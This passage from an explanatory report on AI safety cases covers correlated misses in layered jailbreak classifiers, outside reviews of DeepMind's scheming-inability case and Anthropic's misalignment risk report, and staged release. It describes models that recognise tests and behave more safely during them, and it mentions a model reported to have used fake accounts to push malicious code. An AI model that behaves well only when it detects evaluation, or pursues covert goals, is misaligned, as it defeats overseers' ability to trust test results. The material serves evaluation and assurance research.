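That multiplication fails if both classifiers learned the same shortcut from shared training data. Suppose that both rely on the typical form of published attacks, and that 400 of 10,000 attacks don't have that form. Both classifiers miss all 400. Each also misses 100 of the other 9,600 at random, for a total miss rate of 5%. Only about one of those random misses is shared, so both classifiers miss about 401 attacks, 16 times as many as the multiplication gives.

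In general, if the classifiers have miss rates a and b, then:

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, about 0.79 in this example. The developer can't work out ρ from the two miss rates. If attackers start to avoid the usual form, so that half of all attacks lack it, both classifiers will miss about half of all attacks, and the second layer will add almost no protection.

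Misses can also be correlated without a shared shortcut, if two classifiers are weak on the same kinds of attack. Fomin measured how often Llama Guard, and Llama-3.1-8B when asked to act as a judge, caught different kinds. The last column assumes that their misses are independent within each kind:

| | Llama Guard misses | Llama-3.1-8B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2.6% | 14.2% | 0.4% |
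| Instructions planted in emails and other material | 72.6% | 92.9% | 67.4% |
| An equal mix | 37.6% | 53.6% | 33.9% |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates for the equal mix would give 20.1%, well below the 33.9% in the table.

A second layer can still help a lot if its weaknesses are different. In the same comparison, the guard PromptGuard 2 caught all attempts to extract hidden information, while Llama Guard caught only 15.2%. For harmful requests, PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7% and Llama Guard caught 97.4%. A developer can check whether two layers complement each other by running both on the same attacks and counting the ones that get past both. Some of the attacks should come from sources that neither classifier was trained on, because two classifiers that rely on the same shortcut could still catch familiar attacks.

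Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of critical systems use layers of protection. If engineers have only weak evidence that a component is safe, they may add a guard that checks it while it runs, and they make sure the evidence for the guard is strong. A jailbreak classifier is such a guard for a language model, but it is also machine-learned, so the evidence for it can be weak for the same reasons.

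### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Few safety cases for advanced AI have been published, so each outside review is informative. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's main claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require two abilities, and that tests showed the model did not have both.

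The reviewers' main concern about the tests was similar to the wrong-concept defeater. The tests used proxy tasks as stand-ins for what the model might do in real use. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

A result supports a claim if it would be more likely were the claim true than if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. A jailbreak classifier is about equally likely to get a held-in score of 99.5% whether it learned harmful intent or a shortcut that works on the training datasets. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score is little evidence of which one it learned.

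A test on data from a new source can provide stronger evidence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a classifier that had learned harmful intent would pass such a test 80% of the time, and one that relied on a shortcut would pass 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability that the classifier learned harmful intent from 50% to 80% after a pass. A second, independent test of the same strength would raise it to 94%. But if the same shortcut works on both new sources, the second pass adds little evidence.

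Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numbers of this kind. They considered the probabilities too subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

They also found that important terms had no clear definition:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
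- DeepMind gave no model of the system. Readers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

These gaps affect the evidence as well as the wording. Test results for a language model alone may not apply to the same model with tools and memory. Nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without knowing how bad a failure could be.

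DeepMind had little evidence for its premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. As a counterexample, Barrett and colleagues pointed to the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which affected 8.5 million computers. DeepMind had also listed several defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail, but did not estimate how likely they were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

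The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Its six reviewers worked about a day a week for three months, had little contact with DeepMind, and deliberately looked for reasons to think the system unsafe. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it, found its argument clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

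### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In one section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is low. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

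This last doubt is serious for any safety case. If a method produces a low risk estimate whether the actual risk is low or high, the estimate's likelihood ratio is close to 1, like that of the held-in score.

Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but, as with layered classifiers, only if a single mistake would not undermine several of them at once.

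The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two other reviews found weaker evidence than the conclusion needed. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report, which claimed a very low risk that its models would automate research and development. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated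 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

So a conclusion can be right even when the case for it is poor. But if it depends on what models can't yet do, it may stop being true as developers make them more capable. Barrett and colleagues raise this concern about DeepMind's case too.

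### Models that recognise a test

A safety case for a language model usually relies on the model's own behaviour as well as on a classifier. For instance, the model may refuse a harmful request that the classifier misses. Developers measure this behaviour with tests, but the results may not apply to real use if the model can detect a test and behaves differently during it.

Let t be the share of test items that the model recognises as tests. If it behaves safely on a share s₁ of the items it recognises and s₀ of the others, its expected score is:

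score = t·s₁ + (1 − t)·s₀

Suppose a model recognises 95% of the items in a safety evaluation as tests, and behaves safely on 99.9% of those and 95% of the rest. It will score about 99.7%, but in real use, where there is no test to recognise, it will behave safely only 95% of the time.

Drawing prompts from unfamiliar datasets doesn't solve this problem, because they are still part of a laboratory test. If the model can recognise that it is being tested, every laboratory test is in effect held-in, because all the items share a feature that affects the model's answers and is missing in real use.

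XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in safety tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the tests. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

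The score could have improved because the model became safer or because it learned to recognize tests, so more scores of the same kind can't settle the question. Evidence from real use could help, as could matched prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test.

### How much proof to require before release

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is one of the most demanding approaches to safety cases. It requires confidence in the main claim to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. For jailbreak classifiers, it is credible that the model learned the wrong concept, since researchers have found several that depend on form, trigger words or refusals. Under this standard, a high held-in score could not support a claim about real use until the developer had dealt with that doubt.

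The standard concerns credible doubts, not every conceivable one, so a classifier could pass even though nobody can list every possible shortcut. A developer can test for the shortcuts that researchers have documented in similar systems, search for others, and then make a narrower claim. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because developers don't know where people will use them and don't understand in detail how the models work.

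Feakins and colleagues argue that current safety cases for advanced AI start too late, with tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not because they get through tests without crashing. A case that only confirms a decision to release a system can become what safety engineers call "paper safety".

For a jailbreak classifier, starting earlier would mean examining the data before training. A developer could notice that some datasets contain only attacks, or that no refusal has a "harmful" label. Collecting better data then would probably be easier than finding and removing the shortcut later.

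Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes regular assessments of a company as much more promising than a single assessment of each model at release.

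In a staged release, a developer first gives the system to a small group of users, checks what happens, and then expands access. This helps address the wrong-concept defeater because, unlike any laboratory test, it produces examples from the population that the claim is about.

The failures are hard to find. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million prompts, a classifier with a recall of 79.4% will miss 206 attacks, and one with 99.5% will miss 5. In both cases, the missed attacks are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of harmless prompts that the classifier correctly let through. If people review a random 10,000 of the prompts that the first classifier let through, they can expect to find about two attacks, and more than one time in ten they will find none. A second classifier could help to choose which prompts to review, but not if it misses the same attacks.

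Monitoring is a good substitute for proof before release when failures are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, such as false alarms that annoy users. When a single miss could do great harm, the developer needs strong evidence before the first user gets access, and monitoring can only add to that evidence.

### Answering the defeater and reopening the case

To answer the wrong-concept defeater, a developer needs results that would probably have been different if the classifier had learned a shortcut. The minimum report's source-only baseline, worst new-source result and matched edits are a start. A safety case also needs:

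- A narrower claim, which names the kinds of attack, the threshold and the false-alarm rate. "Catches at least 90% of these four kinds of attack, with false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary prompts" is a claim that tests can support.
- Tests of the complete system, including the language model, its tools and any other guards, with a count of the attacks that get past every layer.
- New sources and edits chosen by people who did not build the classifier. If it gets all of 300 edited prompts right, its true error rate on such prompts is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit).
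- A sample of real prompts from a limited release, labelled by people who can't see the classifier's verdicts.
- An estimate of the remaining risk, and the name of the person who accepted it.

Even all of this would rule out only the shortcuts that the tests could reveal. The developer should list those shortcuts in the safety case so that readers can see which others nobody has tested for.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case also state what observations would make it invalid. For a jailbreak classifier, these events should reopen it:

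- The developer retrains the classifier, even with the same code and data, since identically trained copies can behave differently, as BERT's did.
- The developer changes the threshold, the language model or the instructions. When Fomin tried four versions of the instructions for a language model acting as a judge, the share of planted instructions it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.
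- The system gets new tools, languages or groups of users.
- Someone discovers a new kind of attack, a new shortcut in a similar classifier, or test items in the training data.
- Someone finds that the classifier was not running where the case assumed it was.
- The results of regular tests fall below a limit set in advance.

A limit needs to allow for chance. Suppose the claimed recall is 95% and an outside team writes 200 new attacks each month. If the claim is true, the classifier should miss about 10 attacks a month, and it will miss 18 or more in only about 1% of months, so 18 misses would be a reasonable trigger for reopening the case. If recall were 79.4%, the classifier would miss about 41, and the first test would almost certainly reopen the case.

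Gaps can last a long time if nobody checks for them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised one of its earlier risk ratings as a result.
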